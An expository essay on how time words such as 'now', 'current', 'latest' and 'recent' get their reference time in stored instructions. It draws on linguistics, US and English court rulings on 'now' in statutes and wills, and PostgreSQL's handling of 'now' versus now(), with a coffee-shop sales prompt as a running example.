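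Other superlatives also leave the comparison class open. "The tallest student" may be the tallest in a room or in a country. Linguists also distinguish absolute from relative readings of superlatives, and "Give a prize to the branch that sold the latest model" has both. On the absolute reading, the winner sold the newest model on the market. On the relative reading, it sold a newer model than any other branch did, even if the manufacturer has since released a newer one.

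### Fixed and floating readings

Even when the class, the ordering and the test of availability are settled, the meaning of "the latest version" still depends on the time *t*. The phrase has its fixed reading if *t* is the time of writing, and its floating reading if *t* is the time of each execution.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between *de re* ("about the thing") and *de dicto* ("about what is said"). An owner means "the latest model" *de re* if she has the machines in her stockroom in mind, and *de dicto* if she wants whichever machine fits the description. The fixed reading is slightly broader than the *de re* one, because "install the version that is latest today" refers to a single release even if the owner doesn't know which one it is.

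A phrase with two descriptions in it can need two times. "The current price of the latest model" has four combinations:

- The November 2026 price of the November 2026 model is what most customers want.
- The November 2026 price of the March 2025 model makes sense if the owner is clearing old stock.
- The March 2025 price of the March 2025 model could matter to a customer who kept an old quotation.
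- The March 2025 price of the November 2026 model may not exist, because nobody was selling that machine yet.

So a reader who has worked out what time "current" refers to can't assume that "latest" refers to the same time. The owner could help by writing "whichever model is latest when the customer asks", or by naming the machine. Programmers do something similar with version tags and lockfiles.

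### The time of a noun

Verbs carry tense but English nouns don't, so it is harder to tell when a noun is supposed to apply. Musan (1995), in *On the Temporal Interpretation of Noun Phrases*, calls the period during which a noun is meant to apply to someone its predication time. She starts from work by the linguist Mürvet Enç, whose best-known example is "Every fugitive is now in jail." This means that everyone who was a fugitive is in jail now. As Shimada explains in *A Scope Theory of Non-presuppositional Noun Phrases*, the sentence would contradict itself if "fugitive" and "in jail" applied at the same time.

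Enç concluded that context alone determines the time at which a noun applies, whatever the tense of the sentence. In one of her examples, "Every member of our investment club will buy a house" can cover both present members and people who join later. Similarly, an instruction to send a voucher to every member of a shop's loyalty club could mean the members when it was written, the members on the day of sending, or everyone who is ever a member. Under the last reading, a clerk would have to keep sending vouchers as people join.

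Musan found sentences that give context less freedom:

> Many fugitives are now in jail.
>
> There are now many fugitives in jail.

The people in the first sentence may be former fugitives whom the police have caught. Those in the second must be fugitives now, so they must have escaped from something other than the jail. Similarly, "In the fifties, all professors were young" can be about today's professors when they were children, but "In the fifties, professors were young", read as a generalization, is about people who were professors then.

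According to Musan, a noun normally refers to the same time as the rest of the clause. It can refer to a different time when the noun phrase is presuppositional, which roughly means that the speaker takes for granted that the group it picks from exists, as with "all professors". Linguists have since proposed counterexamples, so this rule may not always hold.

"The latest model" also takes for granted that such a model exists. If Musan is right, grammar therefore lets the phrase's time differ from the verb's, and "Recommend the latest model" can have either a fixed or a floating reading. An owner who wants the floating reading can make it clearer with a "there is" clause: "If there is a new model in the shop, recommend it." Here the model must be new while it is in the shop, much as the people in Musan's second sentence must be fugitives while they are in jail.

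### What "current" adds

"Current" is often redundant. A customer who asks "What is the price?" wants the current price, and adding the word wouldn't change the assistant's answer. When "current" adds something, it usually excludes an alternative that the listener might otherwise consider. "Email every customer with a subscription" might include people whose subscriptions have lapsed, but "with a current subscription" leaves them out. Adding "current" to Enç's sentence gives "Every current fugitive is now in jail", which has the contradictory reading that English speakers avoided when they heard the original.

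"Current" refers to the time of speaking even when the verb is in the past tense. In "In 2019 the shop's current owner was a student", the owner is whoever owns the shop when the sentence is spoken, and somebody else may have owned it in 2019. A writer who means the owner in 2019 has to write "the then owner" or something similar.

In a stored instruction, "current" can indicate that a value changes. An assistant told to "quote the price" might use a figure elsewhere in the prompt, while one told to "quote the current price" has reason to check whether that figure still holds. This favours a floating reading, in which "current" refers to the price when the instruction is carried out, but the verb can reverse that. If the owner writes "Do not raise the current price before Christmas" and "current" floats, then once somebody raises the price from £400 to £450, the order applies to £450 instead.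 The order has a point only if "current" refers to the price when the order was given or took effect. "Keep the current layout" and "stay with our current supplier" work the same way.

A single order can contain both kinds of description. In "Replace the current filter with the latest one", the current filter is whichever one is in the machine when the technician arrives, and the latest one is the newest filter available then. The technician can identify both without knowing when the order was written.

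### How long "recent" lasts

"Recent" depends on a reference date and a length of time. If the owner tells the assistant to recommend recent arrivals, the assistant needs to know which date to count back from and how far back to go.

How long something stays "recent" depends on the subject. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) models ratings from an earlier survey of native English speakers. For each of six kinds of event, 100 participants judged how well words such as "recently" and "just" fitted an event that had happened a given time ago. For example, they were told that Tom's birthday was a day ago and asked about the statement that he had had it recently. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

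Their model has one part for the word and another for the event. Each event gets a spread σ, which is larger for events that people place on a longer timescale. With the fitted values for "recently", the predicted rating of an event that happened *t* ago is:

rating(*t*) = exp(−½ × ((Φ(*t*/σ) − 0.45) / 0.09)²)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 when *t* is zero and rises towards 1 as time passes since the event. The rating therefore falls over time, and it falls faster when σ is smaller. The values in the last column below are approximate and calculated from the formula.

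| Event | Fitted spread σ | When the rating for "recently" falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| brushing teeth | 16 hours | after 2 hours |
| birthday | 219 days | after 1 month |
| vacation | 275 days | after 5 to 6 weeks |
| sabbatical | 555 days | after 11 weeks |
| year abroad | 862 days | after 4 months |
| marriage | 1,621 days | after 7 to 8 months |

Kenneweg and colleagues compared this with a model that fitted a separate curve to every pair of word and event, and the two predicted the ratings about equally well. That supports the view that the length of time depends on the event while the meaning of "recently" stays the same. However, they tested only six events, all from personal life.

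A computer searching for "recent" events needs a definite cut-off. In *Question Answering over Linked Data with Vague Temporal Adverbials*, Schmidt, Kenneweg and colleagues use the same model to find the most likely span of time, keeping only times whose probability exceeds a threshold. They add this span to a reference time to get the limits of the search. The reference time and the span are explicit, separate settings, so moving the reference time from March 2025 to November 2026 moves the window without changing its length.

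Professional writers use "recent" much more loosely. BMJ Group (2025) reports a study of 1,000 biomedical articles that called a cited work "recent" or used a similar expression. The cited work was most often one year older than the article, and the median gap was four years, but 18% of the works were at least ten years old and the oldest was 37. The median was around two years in fields such as genetics and critical care, and between 8.5 and 14 years in nephrology, veterinary medicine and dentistry. The researchers did not assess whether the older works were still relevant, so some of the writers may have had good reason to call them recent.

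Those gaps run only to the article's publication. If an article from 2015 calls a study from 2011 "recent", a reader in 2026 is looking at fifteen-year-old evidence. In a report like this, "recent" is normally relative to the time of writing. *A Corpus-based Study of Temporal Signals* (2012) similarly interprets "until recently" as a period ending shortly before the document's creation. "More recently" is different because it compares an event with an earlier one in the text.

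Radiopaedia's *Describing recency*, a rule for contributors to the online radiology reference, advises against "recent", "new" and "latest" because such descriptions go out of date, and suggests a date where the reader needs one. This is good advice for reports, but a fixed date can make an instruction outdated. If the owner replaced "recommend recent arrivals" with "recommend machines that arrived since January 2025", the assistant would still be recommending machines from January 2025 in November 2026.

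### When "now" marks a change

The owner's line "We are now closed on Mondays" also suggests that the shop used to open on Mondays. Stojnić and Altshuler (2021), in *Formal properties of now revisited*, explain this with a different theory of "now". In their theory, the word refers to the state that follows a prominent event, and the situation the sentence describes must overlap that state. For the shop, the event would be the owner's decision to stop opening on Mondays.

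Proponents of the theory support it by contrasting "I hit him because he hit me", which is fine, with "I hit him because he now hit me", which is odd. "Because" places his blow before the speaker's, while "now" places it in the aftermath of the speaker's blow, and no event can satisfy both.

Researchers disagree about how reliably "now" signals a change. *Discourse properties of now* (2017), a study of narrative examples from the British National Corpus, concludes that it always does. Stojnić and Altshuler think it often does, but they give this exception: "The janitor turned off the lights. The room was empty now." The room may have been empty before the janitor turned off the lights. Their exception is convincing for stories, but the shop's line isn't part of one, and a customer would naturally take it to announce new hours.

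Such examples also show that "now" can refer to a past time in a story. *Are 'here' and 'now' indexicals?* (2001) treats this use as normal and compares the word to demonstratives such as "that". Stojnić and Altshuler argue that "now" strictly refers to a state, but acknowledge that much of their analysis would still hold if it referred to the time of that state. On either account, the reader still has to work out which state or time is meant.

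Read as of the time of writing, the owner's line means that the change took effect by 3 March 2025, but it leaves open how long the Monday closing would last. By writing "From now on we will be closed on Mondays", the owner would make a longer commitment, but could break that too.

The word still helps an assistant weigh conflicting evidence. Suppose it finds a directory entry from 2024 that lists Monday hours, and a notice from October 2026 that also lists them. The "now" in the prompt is a reason to discount the directory entry, which describes the shop before the change, but not the notice, which is nineteen months newer than the prompt. The assistant can only make this distinction if it knows when the owner wrote the line.

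In step-by-step instructions, "now" often refers to the state after the previous step. "Empty the tray. Now press the green button" means that the user should press the button once the tray is empty, whatever the time. Stojnić and Altshuler discuss statements, but their theory extends easily to this use. An assistant that took this "now" to mean "immediately" might tell the user to press the button while the tray is still full.

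### Usual anchors

The anchors in this table are defaults for a reader who has no better evidence of what the author meant. They come from examples like those above, and no survey has tested the whole list.

| Word | Usual anchor in an order | Usual anchor in a report | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "now" | execution time | writing time | a message meant to be true when someone reads or hears it; an earlier step in a procedure |
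| "today" | the day of execution | the day of writing | a date in the text; evidence that the author expected someone to act the same day |
| "now" marking a change | the completion of the previous step | writing time for the change, with no end date for the new state | a stated start or end date; a story set in the past |
| "current" | execution time | writing time | verbs such as "keep", which fix the value when the order is given or takes effect |
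| "recent" | execution time, with a length that suits the subject | writing time, with a length that suits the subject | a stated period; a comparison such as "more recently" |
| "latest" | execution time, ordered by date or place in a series | writing time, with the same orderings | a named version; a purpose such as clearing old stock; a publisher's own label |
| "newest" | execution time, usually ordered by date | writing time, usually ordered by date | a named item; a stated date |

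## Court rulings on "now" in old statutes and wills

When land or money depends on what "now" refers to, people sometimes go to court, where each side argues for its own anchor and the judges must choose one and give reasons. Their rulings are useful evidence because the texts were written for practical use, not as puzzles, and decades may separate writing time from execution time. But judges also follow rules that other readers don't know, and some of these rules settle the anchor before anyone looks closely at the word.

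### Thirty-one acres in Rhode Island

The US Supreme Court's *Carcieri v. Salazar* (2009) concerned the word "now" in the Indian Reorganization Act, which became law on 18 June 1934. The Act lets the Secretary of the Interior acquire land and hold it in trust "for the purpose of providing land for Indians". State and local governments cannot tax such land. The Act's definition of "Indian" includes members of "any recognized Indian tribe now under Federal jurisdiction".

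In 1880 Rhode Island persuaded the Narragansett Indian Tribe to give up its tribal authority and sell all but two acres of its remaining reservation for $5,000. Between 1927 and 1937 federal officials turned down tribe members' requests for help because they considered the tribe to be under the jurisdiction of the New England states. The federal government did not recognise the tribe until 1983. In 1991 the tribe's housing authority bought 31 acres in the town of Charlestown, and in 1998 the Secretary of the Interior agreed to take the land into trust. The state, its governor and the town objected.

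Both sides agreed that the case depended on "now". The tribe qualified if the word referred to 1998, when the Secretary acted, but the Secretary had no power to take the land if it referred to 1934.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Rhode Island, sided with the Secretary in 2007. Its judges found "now" ambiguous because it could mean either when Congress enacted the statute or when the Secretary invokes it, though they admitted that readers might first take it to mean the date of enactment. Congress had used "now" for the time of application in other statutes, and the judges thought that the rest of the Act supported both readings. They therefore applied the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

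The Supreme Court reversed this decision. Justice Thomas, writing for a majority of six, began with dictionaries from the period. *Webster's* of 1934 defined "now" as "at the present time; at this moment; at the time of speaking". This definition helps little, because the dispute was about which moment counts as the time of speaking when officials keep applying the same text. In Kaplan's terms, the dictionary gives the word's character but not the context. *Black's Law Dictionary* of 1933 does give a context, adding that "now" in a statute ordinarily refers to the date when the statute takes effect.

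Thomas then looked at the rest of the Act. One section mentioned measures about the Navajo reservation "now pending in Congress", which could only be bills of 1934. Another covered jobs that the Indian Office maintains "now or hereafter", and a third covered reservations "now existing or established hereafter". American courts presume that Congress has a reason for putting words in one section and leaving them out of another. So if Congress had wanted the definition to cover later tribes, Thomas reasoned, it would have added "or hereafter" there too, or left out "now".

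His other main evidence was a March 1936 letter from John Collier, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, to officials who would help carry out the Act. Collier paraphrased the definition as covering members of any recognised tribe that "was under Federal jurisdiction at the date of the Act". He was a principal author of the Act and had apparently suggested the disputed phrase himself.

The majority declined to consider which reading made better policy. The Secretary's side argued that the Act was meant to strengthen Indian communities in general, whatever their status in 1934. Rhode Island's side argued that the trust power was meant to reverse land losses under an earlier federal law, and that the tribes under federal jurisdiction were the ones that had suffered them. Both purposes are plausible, so considering the Act's purpose would not have been enough to decide which date "now" referred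 to.

### "Now or hereafter" against 1 June 1934

Besides members of tribes "now under Federal jurisdiction", the same definition covers their descendants who were living on a reservation on 1 June 1934. The First Circuit had suggested that Congress could have been equally specific if it had wanted "now" to mean the date of enactment. Thomas describes this argument in his opinion but does not answer it.

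The Act became law on 18 June, so anyone who meant 1 June had to write the date, since "now" would not naturally refer to a day seventeen days earlier. "Now" was good enough for the day of enactment, and nobody could yet know what that day would be when Collier suggested his phrase at a Senate hearing. This weakens the First Circuit's argument, though it keeps some force because Collier could still have written "at the date of this Act", as he did in his letter. But the argument shows only that Congress might have been clearer, which is equally true if Congress meant "now" to refer to whenever the Act was applied.

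The June 1934 date slightly supports reading "now" as 1934. If "now" meant the time the statute is applied, a tribe that came under federal jurisdiction in 1983 would be covered, and its members' descendants would then qualify through where they lived in June 1934, about half a century earlier. That rule would be odd, though possible.

The phrase "now or hereafter" in the section on jobs is better evidence than the date. If "now" there already meant "whenever someone applies this Act", "hereafter" would add nothing, so that "now" refers to a fixed time, as does the one in "now pending in Congress". The weak step is assuming that the drafters used the word the same way in the definition. Lawyers write "now or hereafter" as a set phrase, and someone who uses it in one place may not have thought about what leaving it out would mean in another.

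The argument that a floating "now" would be redundant is also weaker for ordinary writing than for statutes. Courts try to give effect to every word of a statute, but people often add a time word that changes nothing, as in "the current price". The owner of the coffee-machine shop could write "tell customers what we now charge" without meaning to freeze her prices.

I find Collier's letter the most persuasive part of the majority's case because Collier had suggested the word "now" and explained it less than two years later, long before the dispute over these 31 acres. Its weakness is that it gives one official's reading of an Act that Congress passed.

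### Eight votes for 1934, for different reasons

Justice Breyer joined the majority but wrote that, on the wording alone, "now" could refer to either 1934 or the time when the Secretary exercises his power. He chose 1934 because the hearing record convinced him that Congress had intended it. Despite the ambiguity, he refused to defer to the Department of the Interior because he saw no sign that Congress had wanted the Department to decide which time the word meant.

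Justices Souter and Ginsburg agreed with Breyer on all this, but wanted to send the case back so that the tribe could argue that it had been under federal jurisdiction in 1934. Eight of the nine justices therefore took "now" to mean 1934, though three of them thought the word alone did not settle the question.

Justice Stevens dissented without deciding which date "now" refers to. The Act lets the Secretary take land for an "Indian tribe or individual Indian", and it defines "tribe" separately, without using "now". He thought the majority had turned "now" into the most important word in the Act. Thomas replied that the definition of "tribe" itself refers to an "Indian tribe", so the limit on "Indian" applies there too.

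Breyer added that "now" could refer to 1934 even if officials learned only later which tribes the Act had covered at that time. After 1934 the Department listed 258 tribes as covered by the Act, and it wrongly left some out. It did not recognise the Stillaguamish Tribe until 1976, but the tribe had held treaty rights against the United States since 1855. The Department therefore concluded that it could take land into trust for the tribe.

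The definition as a whole needs several times, much as "the current price of the latest model" can need two:

| Words in the definition | Time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "are members" | when the Secretary acts | otherwise the power would lapse as the members of 1934 died |
| "recognized" | any time before the Secretary acts | Breyer, Souter and Ginsburg found no time limit on recognition |
| "now under Federal jurisdiction" | June 1934 | the Court's ruling |
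| "on June 1, 1934, residing" | 1 June 1934 | the written date |
| "the present boundaries" of a reservation | probably June 1934 | it describes where people lived on the written date, though nobody argued about it in this case |

### Proving what was true in 1934

After the ruling, tribes that had gained recognition late had to prove that they were under federal jurisdiction in 1934, unless another statute covered them. The Department of the Interior set out standards of proof in a March 2014 memorandum, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Carcieri v. Salazar* (Murphy, 2016). In July 2016, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a decision to take land into trust for a tribe that the government had not acknowledged until 2002.

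A day earlier, a court in Massachusetts had ruled against the Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe, which gained recognition in 2007. The Department had relied on the part of the definition that covers descendants of "such members". It thought those words were ambiguous, but the judge held that they plainly carried over the requirement of federal jurisdiction in 1934. Reading "now" as 1934 therefore also limited a part of the definition that doesn't contain the word.

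The First Circuit upheld the Massachusetts ruling in 2020. In December 2021 the Department found that the Mashpee had been under federal jurisdiction in 1934 and therefore qualified under the first part of the definition. At the end of 2023 it put its tests for such cases into a regulation. Murphy lists four bills from 2015 and 2016 that would have extended the trust power to all federally recognised tribes, but none became law.

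The Supreme Court has also overruled *Chevron*, the method that the First Circuit used in 2007, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court that finds "now" ambiguous today must decide for itself which reading is best rather than leave the choice to the agency.

### "Now" in 1802, copied in 1874

Breyer cited one case in which "now" referred to the time of enactment and two in which it referred to a later time. The first was *Montana v. Kennedy*, in which Harlan (1961) wrote the Supreme Court's opinion. The government wanted to deport a man who was born in Italy in 1906 to an American mother and an Italian father and had lived in the United States since he was a baby. He relied on a statute that gave citizenship to foreign-born children of "persons who now are, or have been citizens". The Court held that this covered only children whose parents were citizens on or before 14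 April 1802, so it did not help him.

Harlan relied less on the word itself than on how lawyers and legislators had responded to it. In 1854 Horace Binney, a leading lawyer, published an article arguing that "now" confined the statute to people who were citizens by 1802. Congress accepted this reading and passed a law in 1855 to fill the gap, but only for children of citizen fathers. One congressman explained that under the old rule, children born abroad to a man alive on 14 April 1802 were citizens, while those of a man born the next day were aliens. Later courts and Congresses took the same view. By 1961 a system of citizenship law depended on that reading of "now", and Harlan saw no sign that Congress had ever meant to replace it.

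Congress had re-enacted the statute in 1874 with "now are" still in it, so a reader who looked up when the provision in force was enacted would have got 1874. The Court kept 1802 because nothing about the re-enactment suggested that Congress meant to update the old words. Similarly, if the shop owner had copied "we are now closed on Mondays" from a 2019 prompt into her March 2025 prompt, the later date wouldn't be evidence that she had checked the shop's hours that day.

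### "Now able" to work

The Sixth Circuit's *Difford v. Secretary of Health & Human Services*, decided in August 1990, is one of the two cases Breyer cited as examples of "now" referring to a later time. Robert Difford had received disability benefits from 1976 because of an inflammation affecting his spinal cord. The government stopped them in August 1982. In January 1985 he hurt his knee and back in an accident at work, and he did not work again.

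In 1984 Congress passed a new test. Officials could end someone's benefits only if the evidence showed medical improvement and that the person "is now able to engage in substantial gainful activity". Difford asked for a review under this test. In January 1988 an administrative law judge, an official who hears appeals within the agency, upheld the 1982 decision without considering any evidence about Difford's health after that year. Difford argued that the judge should have considered all the impairments he had in 1988.

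The Sixth Circuit agreed with Difford. According to the Social Security Administration's *Implementation of the Difford Acquiescence Ruling* (1994), the agency had to determine his ability to work as of the hearing. Judge Daughtrey, writing for the same court in 1995, restated the rule that the decision depended on the claimant's condition at the hearing, not their condition when benefits ended.

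*Difford* supports Breyer's point that "now" in a statute need not refer to the time of enactment, although nobody in the case thought the word had that meaning. Difford's health in 1984 mattered to neither side, and the choice was whether "now" referred to the original decision in 1982 or the review in 1988. "Execution time" can also be ambiguous when one official carries out an instruction and another later checks the result.

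Besides "now", the judges had other wording that favours a fresh assessment. The statute told officials to use all the evidence in the file, including new evidence about the person's "prior or current condition", and the Social Security Administration's own regulations referred to "current impairments". The agency, however, issued a ruling that applied the decision only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit (Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee). In 2012 another federal appeals court, in *Hagans v. Commissioner of Social Security*, accepted the agency's view that the date when benefits stopped was the right one. In 2013 the agency changed its position and adopted the later date nationwide.

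The "now" in "is now able to engage" could not plausibly mean the date of enactment, because the statute describes a test that officials apply to one person at a time, and some of those people weren't yet ill, or even born, in 1984. If nothing could have fit a description when it was written, a reader can rule out the time of writing without knowing anything about the author. The reader needs more evidence in a case like *Carcieri*, because Congress could have listed the tribes that were under federal jurisdiction in 1934.

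### Wills that speak from death

Breyer's other example of a later "now" comes from *Lusk's Estate* (Linn, 1939), a Supreme Court of Pennsylvania case about a will. In 1922 Lusk made a will leaving his wife "My house and lot in which I now reside", in the Second Ward of New Castle. He later sold that house and bought another in the same ward, where he was living when he died in 1931. His grandson's guardian argued that "now" meant 1922, so the gift did not cover the new house, but the court gave the house to the widow.

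Breyer cited the case as showing that property "now" owned can mean property owned when a will takes effect. This is a fair summary of the result, but it leaves out a statute that largely explains it. Under the older common law, a will did not dispose of land that its maker, the testator, bought after making it. Legislators in England and America changed this, and Pennsylvania's version was almost word for word the English *Wills Act 1837, Section 24*. Under section 24, courts read a will, as regards the property in it, "as if it had been executed immediately before the death of the testator", unless the will shows "a contrary intention".

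The testator signed the will in 1922, but the section requires the reader to treat it as if he had signed it just before he died in 1931. This legal fiction changes the context to which the reader applies Kaplan's rule for "now", so the rule itself can stay the same.

Unfortunately, the rule goes in a circle when the will itself contains "now":

- If "now" refers to the day when the testator really signed, it may show a contrary intention, and the fiction does not apply to that gift.
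- If the reader applies the fiction first, "now" refers to the moment before death, and it shows no contrary intention at all.

Both readings are consistent with section 24, so a court needs another reason to choose between them. Linn considered what "now" added to the description. He noted that people use the word in several senses, and he read it in context. Lusk's main concern in the will was his wife, and the whole phrase described their home. If he had wanted to give her only the house of 1922, he could have written its street number or boundaries.

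Linn tested this with invented addresses. If Lusk had left his wife their residence at 20 North Mill Street, then sold it and moved to 306 East Moody Street, she would not have received the new house. If he had stayed at North Mill Street and added part of the next lot to the property, she would have received all of it. Linn cited several English decisions for the second example, including *Castle v. Fox* and *In re Willis* (1911). He also cited *In re Willis* for his conclusion that "now" referred to the time when the will took effect.

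English courts have sometimes read "now" more strictly. In *Cole v Scott* (1849), a testator left the estates "now vested" in him, and the court held that land he bought later did not pass. The contrast with Lusk's will makes sense because a reader can take "now" out of "the house in which I now reside" and still know that the testator means his home, whereas in "the estates now vested in me" the word looks like a limit on which estates he is giving away. The test is useful, but judges can disagree about what a word contributes. Linn's decision also depended on the fact that both houses happened to be in the same ward.

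### Reading from the testator's armchair

Section 24 covers only property. English judges interpret the testator's words by looking at the circumstances when he wrote them. In *Peter Wilkinson v Jacqueline Ann Kirkham & Ors* (Clark, 2026), the English High Court applied the "armchair principle" of 1880, which lets a judge imagine sitting in the testator's armchair and consider the circumstances in which he made the will.

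John Whewell signed his will in August 2007. He left the remainder of his estate to his cousin Lily Mason or, if she died before him, to "the daughter of Lily Mason". Mason had two daughters. She died in 2018, and Whewell died in 2020. The will contained no time word, and section 24 did not settle the question. Clark asked what Whewell knew and wanted in 2007. Whewell knew both daughters well enough to name one if he had wanted to choose between them, he was no closer to one than to the other, and he had named a friend's daughters elsewhere in the will. Clark concluded that the singular was probably a slip and that the two daughters should share the remainder equally.

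The armchair principle and section 24 can both apply to the same gift. In Lusk's case, a reader can use the circumstances of 1922 to learn that "my house and lot in which I now reside" meant the couple's home, and then use those of 1931 to identify which house was their home.

For beneficiaries, the usual reference date is different again. According to an article that CTT Group, a firm that trains advisers on wills, placed in Today's Wills and Probate, a gift to "my housekeeper" goes to whoever had the job when the testator signed, unless the will shows otherwise. A gift to "my grandchildren" is an exception, because it describes a class that can grow. The article also treats "my car" as the car owned at signing, because "my" can show a contrary intention. In Linn, "my house" did not have that effect. The article cites no cases, so it is better evidence of what advisers tell clients than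 of how a particular judge would rule.

It also warns about codicils, which are additions to an existing will. A codicil counts as remaking the whole will on the codicil's date, so someone who adds one only to change the executor may unknowingly leave money to a new housekeeper. By contrast, Congress's 1874 re-enactment did not change the date that "now" referred to. Lawyers could specify either result in advance, but someone who edits one line of an old text seldom thinks about the time words in the others. An assistant that sees only the date of a prompt's last edit can't tell which lines the owner reread.

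### Statutes that are "always speaking"

Courts can treat a statute as "always speaking", which means applying its general words to things that did not exist, or that nobody had thought of, when the legislature passed it. Canada has put this doctrine into its Interpretation Act: "The law shall be considered as always speaking". Under the same section, wording in the present tense applies to circumstances as they arise.

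The House of Lords, then the highest court in Britain, relied on the doctrine in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003). A 1990 Act regulated work on human embryos and defined an embryo in terms of completed fertilisation. Scientists later learned to create embryos by cell nuclear replacement, a cloning technique that involves no fertilisation. The judges held that the Act covered these embryos too. They reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos created outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew no other way to create them.

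Lord Bingham illustrated the limit with an old statute about dogs. Judges can apply it to an animal that people did not class as a dog when Parliament passed it but do now, because the class can gain members. They cannot apply it to cats, however sensible that would be, because a judge may not replace the class with another.

Law outside a statute can also limit how far its words extend to new things. In *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v HMRC* (2023), a newspaper publisher argued that the zero rate of value added tax on "newspapers" covered digital editions. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. European law had let Britain keep the zero rates it had in 1991 but not extend them, so "newspapers" could not be read to include a new kind of product.

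The doctrine therefore concerns only general words such as "embryo", which don't refer to a particular time. A drafter may add "now" to stop a class from growing, which is how the *Carcieri* majority understood the word. In the shop's prompt, "recommend a machine with a milk frother" can apply to machines designed after March 2025. "Recommend one of the machines we now stock" is harder to interpret, because the owner may have wanted a fixed list.

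### The present tense in American statutes

Under the Dictionary Act, in which Congress defines terms for federal statutes, words in the present tense include the future as well as the present, unless the context indicates otherwise. An offence that applies to anyone who "travels" therefore covers journeys made after enactment.

The rule does not extend the present tense to the past. In *Carr v. United States* (2010), the government had prosecuted a man under a 2006 law that punished sex offenders who travel to another state and fail to register there. He had moved before Congress passed the law. The Supreme Court held that "travels" did not cover his journey, and it noted that the Dictionary Act extends the present tense only to the future. The verb kept applying to new cases each year, but the date of the law still set the starting point.

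The rule also depends on context, which includes an added "now". "Tribes that are under federal jurisdiction" would probably have covered the Narragansett, but "tribes now under federal jurisdiction" gave the Court a reason to count only tribes under that jurisdiction in 1934. A writer who wants a condition to be checked when the instruction is carried out is safer with a plain present tense than with "now", at least if an American judge will interpret it.

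### How far the rulings carry over

Court rulings are a biased sample of how "now" is used, because people rarely litigate its meaning when it is obvious. The rulings therefore can't show how often the word refers to the time of reading rather than the time of writing in ordinary use. They also can't show how ordinary readers understand it, and neither court in *Carcieri* surveyed English speakers. The Supreme Court majority in that case called the phrase unambiguous after consulting two dictionaries, several precedents and an official's letter, while most of the First Circuit's judges had found it ambiguous.

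Judges also choose an anchor for reasons that do not apply elsewhere. Harlan accepted a result he called harsh, partly because reading "now" differently would have upset more than a century of citizenship law. A court may leave it to Congress to correct a bad result, whereas an employee can phone the shop's owner before doing any harm. The right reading for a statute may therefore be wrong for a sales prompt or for a permission someone has given an AI system.

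Even within the law, one ruling on "now" may not settle the next. Clark accepted that earlier decisions on other people's wills gave only limited help. Daughtrey's court declined in 1995 to extend *Difford* to a case that looked the same on first reading. What carries over best is the kind of evidence that persuaded judges, and a reader outside court can sometimes look for the same thing:

| Evidence that persuaded judges | Where it mattered | What the shop's assistant could look for |
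|---|---|---|
| other uses of the word in the same text | "now or hereafter" in *Carcieri* | lines that separate "now" from "from now on" |
| the author's own paraphrase, from before the dispute | Collier's letter in *Carcieri* | an email or comment in which the owner explains the line |
| how people had long acted on the text | *Montana* | earlier chats that the owner read and did not correct |
| instructions to use new evidence | *Difford* | access to a live price list, with an order to check it |
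| whether "now" limits the description or merely accompanies it | *Lusk's Estate* and *Cole v Scott* | whether the line still identifies the right thing without the word |
| a default rule that the author presumably knew | section 24 and the Dictionary Act | a stated rule, if the developer has written one |

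## Rules in software and technical standards that settle the time in advance

The Supreme Court had months to decide which "now" Congress meant in *Carcieri*, but a database storing an order must process the word within a few thousandths of a second, without human help. Its designers therefore have to choose beforehand which time the word refers to. Bodies that write technical standards and regulations have made similar choices in their rules. Many of these rules are decades old, and users' complaints about them show the drawbacks of each choice.

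### 'now' and now() in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL is a widely used open-source database. Suppose the coffee-machine shop keeps its orders there, in a table with one row per order. The shop's developer wants each new row to carry the time when the order came in. She gives that column a default, which is a value that the database fills in when a new row doesn't supply one. The default is a stored instruction, because she writes it once and the database carries it out at every insertion. She could write it in two ways:

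```
create table orders (id int, received timestamp default 'now');
create table orders (id int, received timestamp default now());
```

Suppose she runs the first definition at 09:00 on 3 March 2025.

1. PostgreSQL reads `'now'`. The quotation marks make it a constant, a piece of text that stands for a value, as `'2025-03-03'` would.
2. Because the column holds timestamps (dates with a time of day), the database converts the text to a timestamp immediately.
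3. It saves 3 March 2025, 09:00 as the default. The word "now" is no longer in the definition.
4. Each time someone adds an order, it copies the saved timestamp into the row.

In the second definition, `now()` is a call to a function that returns the time. The database saves the call and runs it whenever a row needs the default.

| Order | When the row is inserted | "received" with `'now'` | "received" with `now()` |
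|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March 2025, 10:15 | 3 March 2025, 09:00 | 3 March 2025, 10:15 |
| 2 | 4 March 2025, 14:30 | 3 March 2025, 09:00 | 4 March 2025, 14:30 |
| 3 | 20 November 2026, 16:40 | 3 March 2025, 09:00 | 20 November 2026, 16:40 |

Programmers call the first method early evaluation, which fixes the time that "now" refers to, and the second late evaluation, which lets that time change. *Date/Time Functions and Operators*, a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, tells users not to write the quoted form of "now" for a value that the database will need later, because "the time of the table creation would be used!"

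Writing a default as `'now()'`, with the brackets inside the quotation marks, still fixes the time when the table is defined. In a test session from PostgreSQL (2003), a user did this, and the table's definition then showed a fixed timestamp from 31 August 2003. PostgreSQL ignores punctuation at the end of the quoted text, so `'now!!'` would have had the same effect.

### Users who froze the time by accident

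Leon (1999), in *'Default' troubles again. This time with time :)))*, reported that three rows he had inserted one after another were all stamped 14:40:02 on 18 July. Tom Lane, one of PostgreSQL's developers, explained that the database had converted `'now'` to a fixed time in advance, and suggested writing `text 'now'` instead. Leon tried this and got the same frozen time, because it worked for only one of the database's two date-and-time types and he was using the other. Another developer nevertheless added the suggestion to the project's FAQ, and Lane pointed out that it had not worked for Leon. The FAQ then recommended `now()`.

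Nothing in Leon's table showed that the times were wrong. Winter (2005), in *Defaulting a column to 'now'*, did get error messages, because the identical times broke his table's rule against duplicates. A developer who notices the mistake months later can correct the definition, but the true times of the old orders may be lost.

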